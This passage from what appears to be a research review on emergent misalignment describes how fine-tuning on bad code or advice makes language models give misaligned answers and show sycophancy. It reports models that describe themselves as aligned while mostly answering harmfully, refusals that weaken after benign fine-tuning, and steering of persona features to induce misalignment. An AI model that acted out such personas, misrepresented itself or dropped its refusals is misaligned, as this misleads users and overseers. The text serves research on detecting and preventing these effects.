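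Graders also disagree about how bad an answer is. In the same study, people scored 200 answers, and their scores correlated at only 0.60 with the grader's. Schreiber and Goldstein found the same correlation between two grading models. Nadaf's grader used only about ten different scores, so the number of answers below 30 depended heavily on how often it gave one particular score. This level of agreement is enough to distinguish a model that almost never gives misaligned answers from one that gives them a quarter of the time, but too weak to rank two models a few points apart, especially on eight questions.

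These tests can show that narrow training can change a model's general behaviour, but not how often it does so in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions likely to bring out bad answers and used deliberately bad training data. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. A dataset with a few accidental errors may be much less risky, although the study did not establish a safe level.

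Nearly all the datasets known to cause the effect were also written by language models. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written web pages, many about villains and domination, the models did not reliably become misaligned. Models did reliably become misaligned when fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same pages. The pairs differed from the pages in both structure and phrasing, so the experiment does not show which difference was responsible.

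### The persona account

According to the leading explanation, a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. Bad code or advice is more likely to come from a malicious speaker than from a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on such examples can therefore lower the loss by strengthening the malicious persona, which also affects answers on other subjects.

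Wang and colleagues looked for such personas inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and its activity rose after training on bad data. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models give fewer of them.

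Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the model's misalignment rate to 62%, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Only a fifth of the features they selected had such an effect, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

These interventions show that persona features can produce misalignment, but not that fine-tuning works through them. To test this more directly, Nadaf identified internal directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one before any fine-tuning, then blocked them throughout training on bad advice. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. However, the model also failed to learn to give the bad advice, which may be the only reason it did not become misaligned. Blocking the directions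 after training removed only 36% of the misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* argues that the model's persona did not change completely, because harmfulness fell with distance from the training prompts, the pattern mentioned in the theory section. A model that had simply become an evil character should behave badly everywhere. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, but this probably overstates how predictable harmfulness is for individual prompts, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation.

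They then compared fine-tuned models with models that had only been told to act evil. On a broader set of prompts, the average correlation was −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the prompted ones. But the prompted models differed widely from one another. In OLMo, the two methods gave almost the same correlation, about −0.65.

The same study found no single direction behind all cases of misalignment. In an OLMo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced the share of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing instead the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

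A model's description of itself may not match its behaviour. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), models trained on insecure code, security or legal data always chose the description of an aligned AI system, although 65 to 97% of their answers were harmful.

Costa and Vicente suggest that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to play distinct characters. They asked GPT-4o to answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. The share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code, so much of the change was not specific to harmful data. Persona features probably contribute to emergent misalignment, but the uneven results do not fit a complete switch to an evil character.

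### Weaker refusals after harmless fine-tuning

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets could make chat models less likely to refuse harmful requests. The effect was smaller than with harmful data.

The type of harmless data turns out to matter. In November 2026, Cao, Lyu and colleagues, in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points. For seven of the models, they ran 21 LoRA fine-tunes on each of five datasets:

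| Dataset | Type | Runs with a rise of at least 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions | 15 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 |

All three GSM8K cases came from one model, OLMo-2-13B. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after GSM8K training in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, although Llama-3.1-8B still refused in Cao and colleagues' experiment. A developer therefore cannot assume that fine-tuning on a mathematics dataset is safe. The random seed also affects harmful compliance, which differed across three runs with the same model and data by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

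Two grading models agreed on 98.7% of the LoRA models' answers, probably because judging whether an answer complies with a request is easier than judging how misaligned it is. The figure of 84 out of 138 is still not an estimate of the risk in ordinary use, because it depends on the study's mixture of datasets and training methods.

The fine-tuned models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models. Just before the answer began, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weaker refusals, compared with 87% in the others. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues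 that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the part of the model that turns such a distinction into a refusal. The classifier results don't show that the models use this information, but they make simple forgetting an unlikely explanation for the weaker refusals.

### Predicting how far a trait spreads

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked whether the rate at which a model shows a trait on target data predicts the rate on other subjects. They studied two traits, unsafe advice and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), in five models with 7 to 14 billion weights. For unsafe advice, they trained on medical or extreme-sports questions and also tested on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social advice. For sycophancy, they trained on legal or medical questions and also tested on finance, security and sport.

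They fitted a straight line after transforming both rates:

Φ⁻¹(rate on other subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on target data)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.7, the formula predicts that if 50% of a model's answers on the target data show the trait, 31% of its answers on the other subject will too. If 84% do, it predicts 58%.

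For each of 14 pairs of subjects, one line fitted all five models with an R² (the share of variation explained) of at least 0.9. In a harder test, where the researchers predicted a model they had left out when fitting the line, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. The researchers varied the learning rate from far too low to very high, which produced a wide range of results and makes a high R² easier to achieve.

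The predictor is useful when a developer already knows which trait to look for and has measured it on both subjects in other models, but it cannot identify an unexpected trait. Predictions from the original model alone would help more with unexpected traits. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the original model's internal activity on a question could predict how aligned the answer would be after fine-tuning, but they still needed graded answers to learn the relationship.

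### Limiting what the model generalises

When Mukherjee and colleagues changed the learning rate, weight decay or length of training, the trait spread less mostly because the model had learned less of it. Training only the last three layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice even at equal target rates, once the model had learned the trait well, but it made no difference to the spread of sycophancy.

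Schreiber and Goldstein had more success with early stopping. In the seven insecure-code runs that showed emergent misalignment, the last checkpoint without a significant effect had learned 93% of the task on average. With bad medical advice, no such checkpoint had learned 90%, which is closer to what Mukherjee and colleagues found. A non-significant result also doesn't rule out a small effect.

Misalignment can be easy to reverse once someone has noticed it. Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's misalignment rate on their test almost to zero by fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, though some other kinds of bad behaviour did not fully return to their original levels.

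Often the training data contain something useful along with the unwanted trait. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose *Inoculation Adapters* for this case. In one test, the data gave dangerous sports advice in French, and the aim was to teach the model to answer in French without making it misaligned. The method has three steps:

1. Train a LoRA on separate examples that show only the unwanted trait.
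2. Attach it to the model without letting it change, and train a second LoRA on the useful data.
3. Remove the first LoRA and keep the second.

During the second step, the first LoRA already supplies the unwanted trait, which reduces the pressure on the second to learn it. Across nine tests, this method strongly suppressed unwanted traits, but the models kept less of the wanted trait than with inoculation prompting, an older method that instructs the model to show the unwanted trait during training. A more complex version preserved about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning, but it suppressed the unwanted trait less, and more prompts could bring it back. The confidence intervals were too wide to show how much either version improves on older methods. Both versions require the developer to know the unwanted trait in advance and to have examples of it.
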